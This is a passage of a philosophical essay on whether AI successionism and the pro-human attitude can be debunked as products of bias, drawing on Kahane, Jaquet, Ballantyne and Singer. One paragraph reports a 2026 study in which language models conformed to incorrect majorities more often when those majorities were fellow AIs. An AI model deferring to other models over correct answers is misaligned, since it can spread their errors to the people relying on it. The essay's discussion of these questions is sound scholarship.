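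These experiments count against both camps. They challenge the debunking claim that people automatically side with humans against machines, since the participants did so only when the machines seemed alien. They also suggest a cause of successionism that Kulveit does not mention. People who spend their days with charming machines may come to rate humans lower, even though a robot's dancing is not evidence that humans are worth less. So far the experiments concern only the treatment of employees, and it is unknown whether the effect extends to views about the future of the species.

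Fear of machines does not reliably unite humans either. Esade's *The invisible shift* summarises research by Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one study, people who imagined a robot taking their job became more likely to say that immigrant workers should be the first to lose theirs. This supports the idea that threats from technology arouse group loyalty, but the loyalty was to the nation and set people against other humans. To explain attachment to humanity as a whole, the loyalty would have to extend to immigrants too.

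When asked directly, people mostly cite danger as their reason for opposing superhuman AI. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a Future of Life Institute survey of American adults, found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proved safe. The most widely supported reasons against developing it were human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns on this issue, so its choice of questions may have contributed to these results. People are also poor judges of why they believe things, and someone motivated by tribal fear would probably mention extinction too. But a debunker would still have to explain the worry about concentration of power, which is a complaint about other humans and has little to do with machines being different.

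AI systems also show group bias. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often language models went along with a majority against the correct answer. They did so 13.3% of the time when they didn't know which group the others belonged to, and 17.4% of the time when the majority were fellow AIs and the contrast was with humans. In a 1990 experiment on people, the comparable rise was from 32% to 58%. The AI bias is small and concerns conformity, not moral worth. But it matters a little for Kulveit's suggestion that AIs spread successionist ideas, since a model that defers to other models might pass on their opinions.

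The table shows who has used each mechanism against whom. Builders also have a financial motive, which Kulveit does not list. Some of the pro-human entries concern animals or fear of AI rather than the wish for a human future as such.

| Mechanism | Used against successionists | Used against the pro-human attitude or related beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Kulveit: people who build AI can carry on with a clear conscience | Jaquet: people who rank animals low can carry on eating them |
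| Status | Kulveit: believers become heroes on the winning side | Santoro and Monin, in Simmons: people protect humanity's sense of being special; Cowen, as a commenter reports: worriers enjoy having secret insight |
| Dissonance | Kulveit: the belief relieves guilt, grief and dread about AI | Jaquet: the belief relieves guilt about meat; a commenter on Kulveit's post: certainty of doom relieves people of responsibility |
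| Group loyalty | None of these writers | Hanson: fear of difference; Barnett: bias towards humans; Jaquet: tribalism towards animals |

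## Do these explanations also discredit the people who offer them?

Writers on both sides have used self-interest, status and dissonance to explain away the other side's views, but the same reasoning can apply to their own. A critic who says we should distrust successionism because it comforts people has given a reason to distrust any comforting belief, probably including some of the critic's own.

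### When an argument discredits too much

Overgeneralization is the objection that a debunking explanation discredits more beliefs than its author intended. Suppose someone tells you that you believe in democracy only because you grew up in one, so your belief is unjustified. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because they grew up among people who said so, and few have checked. If upbringing is enough to discredit the first belief, it seems to discredit the second as well. Beliefs that the debunker wants to keep but that the same argument would discredit are called partners in guilt, or companions in guilt.

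If an objector shows only that a debunking argument overgeneralizes, the debunker can accept the wider result. Somebody who doubts democracy because of its origins may be happy to doubt monarchy and socialism too. In a partners-in-guilt objection, the objector prevents this reply by picking beliefs that the debunker can't give up. Once the debunker agrees that people who learned astronomy at school are entitled to believe it, upbringing alone can't discredit a belief, and the argument needs a better premise.

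Moral beliefs are often compared with mathematical ones. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if there are ethical truths, and if recognising them has helped to shape what we believe, then explaining moral beliefs only by scientifically detectable causes is as incomplete as explaining competent mathematical beliefs that way. For example, you could explain why a child believes that 7 × 8 = 56 by describing lessons and gold stars, without mentioning that the answer is correct, and the child would still be entitled to the belief. A debunker will answer that we have plenty of independent evidence that people can do arithmetic, whereas our ability to recognise moral truths is what is in dispute. So the comparison shows that a causal explanation is not enough to debunk a belief, but it doesn't show that our moral beliefs are well founded.

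In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) wrote that people who debunk an opponent's belief to support their own should at least make sure first that neither the same influence nor "a similar influence" shaped their own belief. One of his examples is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested that our views on abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia may result from Christianity's two thousand years of dominance in our society. Nietzsche also thought that Christianity had distorted our morals, but he would have counted Singer's utilitarianism among the distortions. If a Christian origin discredits the ban on euthanasia, Singer has to explain why it doesn't discredit utilitarianism.

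Whether a debunker can meet this standard depends on how similar a "similar influence" has to be. If any off-track influence counts, nobody can meet it, since everyone's moral views owe something to luck and upbringing. If only an identical influence counts, the standard is too easy, because a critic could accuse engineers of believing what suits their salaries while he believes what suits his own book sales. On a sensible reading between these two, influences are similar when the reason for distrusting one is also a reason for distrusting the other. A critic who distrusts successionism because it relieves guilt must then ask whether his own view relieves some discomfort of his, even if that discomfort isn't guilt. Nobody can be expected to rule out such influences completely, but a debunker can hope to show that they affect his own belief less than his opponent's.

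### Does Jaquet pass the test?

Jaquet quotes Kahane's condition and accepts that anyone who fails it can at best show that both views are equally doubtful. He distrusts the belief that humans matter more than animals because it comes from tribalism, which evolved and which produces many false beliefs. He considers the objection that our whole moral sense may have evolved too, and that it must also produce many false beliefs, since people disagree so much about ethics. In that case, the belief that speciesism is wrong is as doubtful as the belief that it is right.

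On evolution, Jaquet replies that many philosophers doubt whether a separate moral sense evolved at all. On one view, we judge that stealing is wrong with the same general power of reasoning that tells us that 2 + 2 = 4, and evolution favoured that power because it finds truths. Jaquet borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Our ancestors needed eyes to see things on Earth, but eyes respond to light from any source, so they could also see stars, which did nothing for their survival. Similarly, a creature that can reason may come to know moral truths that are of no use to it.

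Jaquet replies to the worry about disagreement that people argue about the controversial questions and forget how many they agree on. People disagree more about ethics than about what they observe, but no more than they do about metaphysics, the philosophy of religion or the theory of knowledge. So we should be careful with moral intuitions, but we needn't discard them all. The evidence against moral beliefs in general is much weaker than the evidence against those that come from tribalism. Because a belief in human superiority is itself a moral belief, both kinds of evidence count against it.

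This mostly answers the threat of total scepticism, since you can trust your memory in general while distrusting what you remember of one drunken evening. The comparison with the rest of philosophy, which is an appeal to partners in guilt, is also harder for a debunker to resist than it looks. A debunking argument needs a premise about which processes make beliefs unjustified, and that premise belongs to the theory of knowledge. So a debunker can't consistently reply, as a sceptic could, that metaphysics and the theory of knowledge are hopeless too.

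Kahane's condition, however, concerns the debunker's own belief, whereas Jaquet defends our moral faculties in general. His conclusion that speciesism is wrong depends on two particular intuitions: that it would be wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals, and that a merely biological feature can't affect how much someone matters. To meet the condition, he would have to ask where these intuitions come from. They may come from clear thinking, but they may also come partly from the influence of other philosophers. Jaquet reports that most animal ethicists now reject speciesism, and people tend to pick up the opinions of colleagues they admire. I know of no evidence that these intuitions spread this way, but Jaquet doesn't offer any evidence against it.

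The argument may also undermine beliefs about family duties. Most people think they owe their own children more than they owe strangers, which looks like favouritism towards an in-group. Jaquet answers that such beliefs come from evolved altruism towards relatives, and from the give and take of friendship, rather than from tribalism. But he adds that these tendencies evolved too, so the beliefs may be unjustified anyway. A reader who is surer that parents may favour their children than of any theory about evolution will conclude that an evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit a belief. Jaquet could still argue that tribalism has a record of producing errors such as racism, because that argument does not depend on a theory about evolution.

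A successionist who borrows the argument from tribalism has more to check than Jaquet does, because tribes need not be species. Jaquet's examples of tribes include universities, football supporters, fans of a rock band and political parties, and he stresses that people favour whichever group the situation brings to mind. He also suspects that debating speciesism strengthens the participants' tribal intuitions by repeatedly drawing their attention to the line between humans and animals. A debate about AI successors draws attention to the line between humans and machines, which should push people towards the pro-human side, but also to the line between technologists and the people they call doomers. Loyalty to fellow technologists could therefore lead to successionist attitudes as easily as loyalty to humanity could lead to pro-human ones.

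### Could someone write the same post about AI safety?

Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* had the same argument. Richard Ngo thought one could write "a pretty similar post with pretty similar arguments" about AI safety, the movement to which Kulveit belongs. Ngo saw the post as a new weapon for that movement, more sophisticated than the insults the two camps already exchanged, such as calling people who worry about AI neurotic. He also thought it bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts, in this order: one on how ideas spread, neutral enough for both sides to accept, one on why successionism is false, and one on why people believe it. Ngo admitted to a similar fault in a post of his own, which introduced a general idea about power through an attempt to understand "wokeness".

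People have tried to explain away worries about AI in this way. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", and answers that there are incentives for doomsaying. By calling the dangers unrealistic, Ng assumes that the worriers are wrong. Kulveit likewise calls successionism false and leaves the arguments against it to an appendix.

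A post debunking concern about AI safety could follow Kulveit's only partly. On his account, successionism lets people believe that they are heroes, that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. People who campaign to prevent an AI catastrophe can also see themselves as heroes, and many expect to be vindicated. But believing that everyone may die gives them no assurance of a good future, and it causes much of the dread that successionism is supposed to relieve. The post would therefore need other mechanisms, such as the pleasure of having secret insight, which Tyler Cowen suggested. The closest parallel concerns safety researchers employed by AI companies. Kulveit includes the idea that safety work has to happen near the frontier among the stories that relieve the discomfort of building AI.

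The suggestion that near-certainty of doom might be the comfortable belief came from a moderator of LessWrong, the forum that hosts *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. The moderator was questioning their own belief, in the notice that selected the post for wider attention. Kahane's condition requires this self-examination, but hardly anyone else in the discussion attempted it, and the moderator ended up unsure.

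Even a successful explanation of this kind would discredit a forecast about AI, not the pro-human attitude itself. If people overestimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, they lose one reason for keeping humans in charge. They may still want a human future for its own sake, and even a successionist who trusts AI completely would have to argue against that preference.

Kulveit partly agreed with Ngo's criticism. He said he had somewhat overlapping concerns about how beliefs about doom spread, and some notes on the subject, but thought other writers had covered it for LessWrong's readers. He conceded that several examples would have been better than one. He used one because readers find the abstract theory confusing without an example, and he doubted that any choice would have avoided controversy. In his experience, explaining how an ideology spreads "tends to weaken it almost no matter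 what the ideology is".

That last remark weakens his case more than he seems to notice. If such an explanation weakens people's belief in almost any ideology, it would weaken belief in true ones too, so we can't judge whether successionism is true from the fact that readers come away trusting it less. One reader defended the post by saying that preventing succession matters far more than understanding how ideas spread. That may be a good reason to publish the explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct.

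Kulveit also wants people to develop "smart, viable pro-human ideologies", and a commenter responded by turning his arguments into slogans such as "Humans really do matter". After reading Ngo, the same commenter felt bad about producing ammunition. If slogans like these catch on, their popularity will be no better evidence for the pro-human attitude than successionism's popularity is for successionism, because the commenter designed them to be catchy. Their popularity also won't make the arguments behind them any better or worse.

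### Does the method undermine almost every belief?

A different commenter on Kulveit's post made the broadest charge of overgeneralization. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If we ignore the possibility that people reached their views through such a process, and explain those views almost entirely by the relief of discomfort, we risk undermining nearly all belief. The commenter's test case was Cowen's suggestion about the pleasure of secret insight. If that pleasure were the main reason people worried about AI, we would be right to distrust the worry. But the commenter argued that it clearly isn't the main reason for most thoughtful people, and that the story about successionists looks no more convincing unless you already think they are wrong and the worriers are right.

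Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving dissonance, and that many spread because they are useful. He argued that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, handle physical things or coordinate with others, and because the older ideas it draws on seem too weak or unattractive to account for its success. He also doubted that it spreads because the arguments for it are good. He thinks people can find a plausible argument for almost anything in ethics, so he expects those without philosophical discipline to adopt a view for other reasons and find the arguments afterwards.

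This does answer the claim that Kulveit's method undermines almost every belief. Kahane gives the example of Einstein, who might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. His lack of musical talent is part of the causal history of his belief in relativity, but it doesn't discredit the belief, because it left plenty of room for evidence to shape it. An off-track influence debunks a belief only when it prevents this. So Kulveit can say that dissonance has crowded out good reasoning among successionists without implying anything about beliefs in general.

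But his reply does not separate successionism from the pro-human attitude. The belief that humans should steer the future doesn't help anyone predict an eclipse either, though it may help people coordinate. And if questions of value are so hard that clever people can defend almost anything, that applies to clever people who defend a human future too. Kulveit's reasons for preferring a human future, such as the sacrifices past generations made for us, involve the same hard questions. He could respond by showing that the reasoning on his side is better, but then his case would rest on that reasoning, and the psychological explanation would add little.

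### Do philosophers reject successionism?

Kulveit does try to show that the other side's reasoning is worse, by remarking that close to zero philosophers endorse these forms of successionism. If that is true, it would support his theory without relying on his own opinion of the arguments.

The people he quotes fit the claim. They include a market researcher, an investor, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the pseudonymous accelerationist Beff Jezos, and none of them is a philosopher by profession. But he cites no survey. One exception is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017 that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. One such article is compatible with "close to zero", but it shows that a trained philosopher can reach the conclusion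 by argument.

Many more philosophers support successionism's premises than its conclusion. Jaquet reports that most animal ethicists think it wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of their species, which is one of the ideas Kulveit finds in successionism. Most of those ethicists have presumably never called for replacing humanity, and the premise doesn't require them to. But it is a respectable premise for a successionist to start from. The number of successionists also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Kulveit says that people who think rigorously about the future usually end up with some mixture of transhumanist ideas, and the critic Émile Torres would count many transhumanists among those who want our species replaced.

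Agreement among philosophers may have an off-track cause. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any pleasant experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports the philosopher Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of those students become professional philosophers. The consensus may therefore reflect who stays in philosophy. Something similar could explain why few philosophers are successionists, if people who find the idea attractive tend to go and build AI instead. Kulveit would need to rule out this possibility before treating philosophers' silence as independent evidence.

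### When may you dismiss an opponent as biased?

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the reasons people give for setting aside an informed opponent's view. He rejects the reasoning that because you are right, and your opponent is clever and knows the same facts, only bias can explain their mistake. You could use this argument against anybody, including people who know far more than you do, and you would never have to change your mind. People reason this way when they explain successionism by dissonance, or fear of AI by incentives, merely because they are sure the belief is false.

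Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, and the evidence against their view is overwhelming, so it is fair to conclude that something is wrong with how they think. Kulveit tries to treat successionists similarly by remarking that competent readers see clear mistakes in their arguments. But Ballantyne points out that several leading philosophers doubt that any substantial philosophical claim has a knockdown argument behind it. Some arguments for successionism may be plainly bad, such as the one that moves from a law of thermodynamics to what we ought to value. But the evidence against the broader claim, that a world of happy machines could be as good as ours, is not overwhelming in the way the evidence against a flat Earth is.

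A better approach is to point to a specific cause of bias. In a case Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you attend a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct, because you know that parents tend to favour their own children. Ballantyne adds that if the father is a professional judge of such contests, with special training in avoiding favouritism, you can be less sure that he is biased. You need to know that the factor tends to bias people, that it applies to this person, and that you have looked properly for anything that might counteract it. The factor also shouldn't apply to you.

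Kulveit's explanation only partly meets these requirements. The experiments on meat-eaters give some reason to think that dissonance distorts moral judgement. But nobody has measured how much dissonance successionists feel, and Kulveit hardly looks for counteracting factors, such as a habit of taking criticism seriously. Explaining the pro-human attitude by tribalism has the advantage that tribalism affects everyone, but for the same reason the explanation also applies to the successionists who offer it.

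The remaining approach is to start from the assumption that you are unbiased and conclude that, since one of you must be biased, it is the other person. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended something like this, saying that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics. Ballantyne's main objection is that psychologists have found such self-assessments unreliable.

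### Why bias is easier to see in other people

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Ballantyne reviews the evidence, much of it from the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues, who confirmed the tendency by direct testing in 2002. One source of it is that people judge others by what they do, but look inward to check themselves for bias. Looking inward doesn't help, because a biased judgement feels the same as an unbiased one. It may make things worse, since people remember how hard they tried to be fair.

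Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether the blind spot would disappear if people knew their opponents' thoughts as well as their own. They gave participants reports of what other people had been thinking. The participants believed the reports but still attributed more bias to those people than to themselves.

People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, and that anyone informed and objective will agree with them. In a 2005 study by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, American and Canadian students judged the American president's motives for invading Iraq. Those who opposed the invasion attributed more self-interest to him than those who supported it. People's flattering views of themselves add to the effect. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

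Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying high in a small aircraft. She knows that thin air impairs people's judgement without their noticing, so she shouldn't trust her fuel calculations merely because they look right to her. She needs an oxygen meter. The physiologist J. S. Haldane studied the effect by shutting volunteers, himself included, in a steel chamber and pumping out air. Once, observers saw that two men inside had turned blue and could barely stand, so they let air back in. In just legible notes from that moment, the men complained indignantly that somebody had turned the tap.

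There is no good equivalent of the oxygen meter for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgement, but warn that this can leave you surer of it than before. Even psychologists who know the research well seem to be biased. Ballantyne concludes that in difficult disagreements we can dismiss opponents as biased much less often than we would like, and so we should hold our own controversial views with less confidence.

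None of this shows that the accusations are false. Successionists and their critics may each be right about the other side's biases but wrong about their own. But Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, which is a reason to discount accusations from either side somewhat. The studies concern people in general, and there is no reason to think that either camp is an exception.

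People's willingness to admit bias is a poor guide to who is more biased. People readily admit bias towards their friends and children, and Joyce Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Lee Ross suggest that this is because they care about being a loyal friend or a protective parent as well as about seeming fair. Someone who is pro-human may say "of course I'm biased, these are my people" for the same reason, much as Musk cheerfully accepted the label in 2015. A successionist whose self-image depends on being impartial has more to lose by admitting bias. The pro-human person would then look more biased than the successionist, even if both were equally biased.

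### How much is an opponent's belief worth as evidence?

A simple calculation shows how much a successful accusation of bias would achieve. The numbers are invented, and only the way they combine matters. With probability *u*, some off-track influence makes a member of one of the two camps hold that camp's view whether or not it is true. Otherwise the person thinks the question through and reaches the right answer with probability *r*, set here at 0.7.

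If the camp's view is true, the person will hold it with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)*r*, because they either fall under the influence or reason correctly. If the view is false, they will hold it with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*), because they either fall under the influence or reason badly. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a measure of how strongly the person's belief counts in favour of the view:

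[*u* + (1 − *u*)*r*] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)]

A result of 1 would mean that the belief is no evidence at all.

| Probability of off-track influence (*u*) | Chance of holding the view if it is true | Chance of holding it if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

So if you began with no opinion and met one person who held the view free of such influence, their belief would be enough evidence to consider the view more than twice as likely to be true as false. At *u* = 0.8, the same belief is almost no evidence.

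Suppose you meet one person from each camp, and they reached their views independently. If *u* is 0.8 for both, their beliefs cancel out as evidence. If it is 0.8 for the successionist and 0.5 for the pro-human person, the odds shift towards the pro-human view by a factor of 1.31 divided by 1.09, or about 1.2. If you started at 50%, you would then give the pro-human view just under 55%. Even if the pro-human person were entirely free of off-track influence and the successionist stayed at 0.8, you would give it only about 68%. The same figures would favour successionism if the two people's values of *u* were swapped. Proving that the other side is considerably more biased therefore adds rather little support for your own view.

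Having more believers could change this, but only if they thought independently. If ten people with *u* = 0.8 reached the same view separately, their agreement would favour it by about 2.4 to 1, slightly more than the judgment of one person free of the influence. Members of a camp usually read the same essays and talk to one another, so ten of them may provide hardly more evidence than one.

The calculation also covers only what someone's belief is worth as testimony, not what their arguments are worth. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is right, anyone who wants to reject what Marx wrote about alienation has to find a flaw in his reasons. The same is true of an engineer with a guilty conscience who argues for AI successors, or a frightened person who argues against them. Once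 you have the argument, you can check it yourself, so the author's motives no longer matter much.

You can check an argument about value only until you reach the intuitions it rests on, for instance that a happy machine's life is worth as much as a happy human's, or that it isn't. Kahane thinks the origins of a belief matter most at this point, because there are no further reasons to examine. But the intuition you are then relying on is your own, so you have to look into your own history rather than the arguer's.

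## Does impartial concern escape the debunking that partiality suffers?

Natural selection would favour creatures who put themselves and their own kind first. It is much harder to see how it could have favoured counting a stranger's happiness, let alone a machine's, as equal to one's own. So perhaps evolution explains away the pro-human attitude but not the impartial concern that leads some people to successionism. Successionists may find this encouraging, because debunking would then count more against the pro-human attitude than against their own.

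### Breaking Sidgwick's tie

Philosophers developed this argument in a dispute unrelated to machines. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two principles that each seemed rational. Under egoism, each of us should do whatever is best for ourselves. Under universal benevolence, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other. The two principles often support the same act, but when they conflict, Sidgwick could find no rational basis for choosing between them. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason, and it led him to despair of making ethics fully rational.

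De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to break the tie. They start from Sharon Street's version of the global debunking argument, which holds that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our evolved moral beliefs matched objective moral truths. They accept this for many common beliefs, such as the belief that incest is always wrong. But they think universal benevolence is an exception, because people who act on it sometimes give up their own vital interests for strangers, so believing in it would have been a handicap.

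Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that if selection didn't favour belief in universal benevolence, something else must have produced it, and they propose reason. In a passage that the philosopher Michael Hauskeller quotes in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), they suggest that the ability to reason "comes as a package". An ability that evolved to solve practical problems would also let us grasp advanced physics and moral truths, just as, in Huemer's comparison, our eyes can also see stars. Egoism, by contrast, is what we would expect evolution to produce, so they conclude that we should discount its apparent rationality and prefer universal benevolence.

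De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for trusting an intuition. It must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must independently agree with it, and there must be what Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, quotes as "the absence of a plausible explanation" of it as the product of evolution or another process that does not track truth. They cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence of agreement. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that borrows their title, doubts that this evidence is strong. Most of those traditions base kindness on roles and reciprocity, which is very different from impersonal concern for everyone, and an egoist could point out that they also approve of some self-love.

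To use the argument, a successionist has to treat partiality towards humans like egoism, but the analogy is imperfect. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) write that they would expect evolution to have given us concern only for ourselves, our relatives, people we can cooperate with, and members of small groups, typically of no more than 200. Someone who wants eight billion strangers and their descendants to flourish already cares about far more people than this. If the lack of an evolutionary explanation counts in favour of universal benevolence, it also counts in favour of concern for all humanity. The successionist can debunk only the restriction of that concern to humans, which is better explained by tribalism, and tribalism can form around any group.

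The argument also has a central weakness. Hauskeller objects that if our belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability to reason, we can explain the belief without assuming it is true. The idea of a package shows how we could have come to know moral truths, but not that we do know them. Someone could use the same ability to arrive at a false principle that was equally useless to our ancestors.

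Crisp had earlier objected that evolution would favour something between egoism and universal benevolence. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die for one brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, since on average they would carry as many of his genes as he did. Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that this willingness to sacrifice yourself for relatives isn't egoism. But they reply that looking after yourself usually helps you pass on your genes, whereas helping strangers at your own expense usually doesn't, so egoism is still more suspect than universal benevolence. They describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

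### Impartial about what?

Kahane doubts some of these claims about evolution, and notes that philosophers tend to find evolutionary explanations for the views they already reject. But his main objection is that the utilitarian's argument fails even if evolution explains partiality and cannot explain universal benevolence.

The principle of universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what that good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is empty without a theory of well-being. Utilitarians usually fill the gap with the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. But if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains this one. Kahane quotes Street's example of a creature that enjoyed feeling its bones break. Such a creature would have left few descendants compared with creatures that hated the feeling.

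So the belief that pain is bad fails the condition that universal benevolence is supposed to meet. If that failure is enough to discredit partiality, it is enough to discredit this belief too. We would then know that we should treat everyone's good impartially but have no idea what is good for anybody, so we could never use the principle to decide what to do.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, then no theory has an advantage over the others, and we can go on choosing between them as before. Kahane answers that a successful debunking argument would take away our reasons for believing any of them. In any case, evolution doesn't explain them all equally well. It does little to explain the view that the good life is the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, celibate communion with God, or a Nietzschean devotion to beauty that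 "might even revel in pain". If we keep only the beliefs that evolution can't explain, we end up maximising something like that. Kahane thinks it odd to assume that purging all evolutionary influence would leave us with exactly the theory some philosophers already held.

He then looks for ways to save the belief that pain is bad, and finds that each of them either fails or saves partiality too:

- **Deny that evolution explains the belief.** This seems hopeless, and the argument against partiality assumes the opposite. A tendency to put yourself first is no use to you unless you also have some idea of what is good for you. So if evolution selected for selfishness, it must have selected for beliefs about pain, pleasure and death along with it.
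- **Say that reason independently confirms it.** Evolution may have pushed us towards a belief that also turns out to be rational. But many people say that special concern for their children seems just as rational when they reflect on it. If a philosopher could prove them wrong by reasoning alone, the argument from evolution would be unnecessary.
- **Say that we can feel that pain is bad.** We certainly know by introspection that we are in pain, and what it is like. But if the badness of pain is an objective and necessary truth, it is obscure how anyone could find it by looking inward. Evolution would also have disposed us to believe that pain is bad whenever we felt it.
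- **Make it true by definition.** We can understand someone who denies that pain is bad, even if we think they are wrong, so the claim does not seem to follow from the meanings of the words.

Kahane also rejects two other ways to debunk partiality while keeping the belief that pain is bad, because both would protect partiality too. If we can answer the debunker by relying on our firmest moral convictions, partial people can rely on theirs. If we give up objective moral truth, the debunking argument threatens neither belief. Since we must either keep both beliefs or lose both, Kahane advises utilitarians not to use evolutionary debunking arguments.

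### Four answers to Kahane

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in 2014 that we had no need to evolve the *belief* that pain is bad, because the way pain feels is enough to make us avoid it. They argued that the belief that incest is wrong is different, because some people are tempted and the belief helps to restrain them. Jaquet, who is on their side, argues in *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018) that this reply fails. Most people feel disgust at incest, which is also enough to put them off, while masochists and ascetics show that the feel of pain and pleasure doesn't motivate everybody in the usual way. And even if we evolved only a dislike of pain, the belief that pain is bad may have grown out of that dislike, in which case it would still come from an off-track process.

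Jaquet's own solution is to keep objective truths about right and wrong but make a person's well-being depend on that person's attitudes. On this view, pain is bad for us because we dislike it. Evolution made us dislike it, but that doesn't undermine our belief that pain is bad for us, because we know what we dislike. If evolution had made us want pain, pain would have been good for us, and we would have been right to believe that it was.

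This could look like a move made only to escape Kahane's argument, so Jaquet offers independent reasons for it. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of people's good if something could be good for them without appealing to them at all, even when they were rational and well informed. Morality does not seem to depend on people's attitudes in this way. To find out whether Charles Manson's career as a killer was good for him, we would have to know something about his mind, but we can see that he did wrong without knowing what he wanted.

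The solution seems well suited to digital minds, because what is good for an AI would depend on what it wants, however little it resembled us. But it also gives the pro-human side an argument. Many people want humanity to continue. On a theory that equates well-being with getting what you want, replacing humanity would frustrate that desire, and an impartial judge would have to count this as a loss to them. A successionist who adopts this theory cannot dismiss the desire as a bias produced by evolution or tribalism, since Jaquet's defence of pleasure is that a desire counts whatever its origin. However, supporters of such theories disagree about whether events after your death can make your life worse, and enough contented machines might outweigh the loss anyway.

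In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) denies that evolution explains why we hate pain. Kahane and Street assume that injury hurts, and conclude that animals who hated the feeling did better. Bramble argues that our earliest ancestors may have hated pain whenever they felt it, before injury caused them any. A mutation that made injury painful would then have spread because it kept its bearers out of danger. Bramble suggests that the hatred was a response to the fact that pain is bad, which even a simple creature could hardly fail to notice.

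A third possibility is that the painfulness of injury and the hatred of pain evolved together, because hating one feeling is more efficient than hating each danger separately. Bramble concedes that this would debunk our belief. He finds it implausible because any feeling would then have worked, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But how pain seems to us is what the debunker is trying to explain. An animal that regarded pain as an arbitrary alarm might have ignored it, so selection could well have favoured a feeling that seems worth hating. Defenders of partiality can also argue the same way as Bramble. A parent may feel that a child deserves special care from its own parents, and say that animals love their young because they are dimly aware of this.

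Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, accept for the sake of argument that evolution undermines our belief about pain, and ask how this should affect what we do. A debunking argument should make us less confident in a belief, but not certain that it is false. Suppose we then choose the act with the best average score across the moral theories we take seriously, weighted by our confidence in each. Every act scores the same on theories where nothing is good or bad for anyone, so only the other theories affect which act we choose.

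In their example, an evil mastermind lets you electrocute one person to spare two others the same shock. If pain matters, utilitarianism gives 25 points to accepting and 5 to refusing. A theory based on rights gives the reverse. If pain doesn't matter, both acts get 15 points. In the last two rows of the table, shocking people without their consent also counts against accepting under the rights theory, even if the shock does them no harm. When pain doesn't matter, that theory therefore gives 10 points to accepting and 20 to refusing.

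| Confidence in utilitarianism | Confidence that pain is bad | Average score for accepting | Average score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 11.04 | 18.96 |
| 70% | 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 70% | 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 70%, with a right against harmless shocks | 30% | 15.15 | 14.85 |
| 70%, with a right against harmless shocks | 10% | 14.05 | 15.95 |

Debunking the rights theory reverses the decision between the first row and the second. Debunking the badness of pain as well, in the third row, leaves it reversed. So Kahane's dilemma may do less practical damage than it seems to.

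The last two rows matter more for AI. With the extra right, accepting is still narrowly better when you are 30% confident that pain is bad, but refusing is better once that confidence falls to 10%. So if people have rights that don't depend on their welfare, the less sure we are about welfare, the more those rights influence the decision. Amodei objected to giving up self-determination for any gain in efficiency or security. Someone who thinks humans are entitled to govern themselves, whether or not they would be happier under AI, believes in such a right. A successionist who used evolution to cast doubt on beliefs about value in general could therefore strengthen the case against a handover, unless the belief in self-determination lost as much support as the others.

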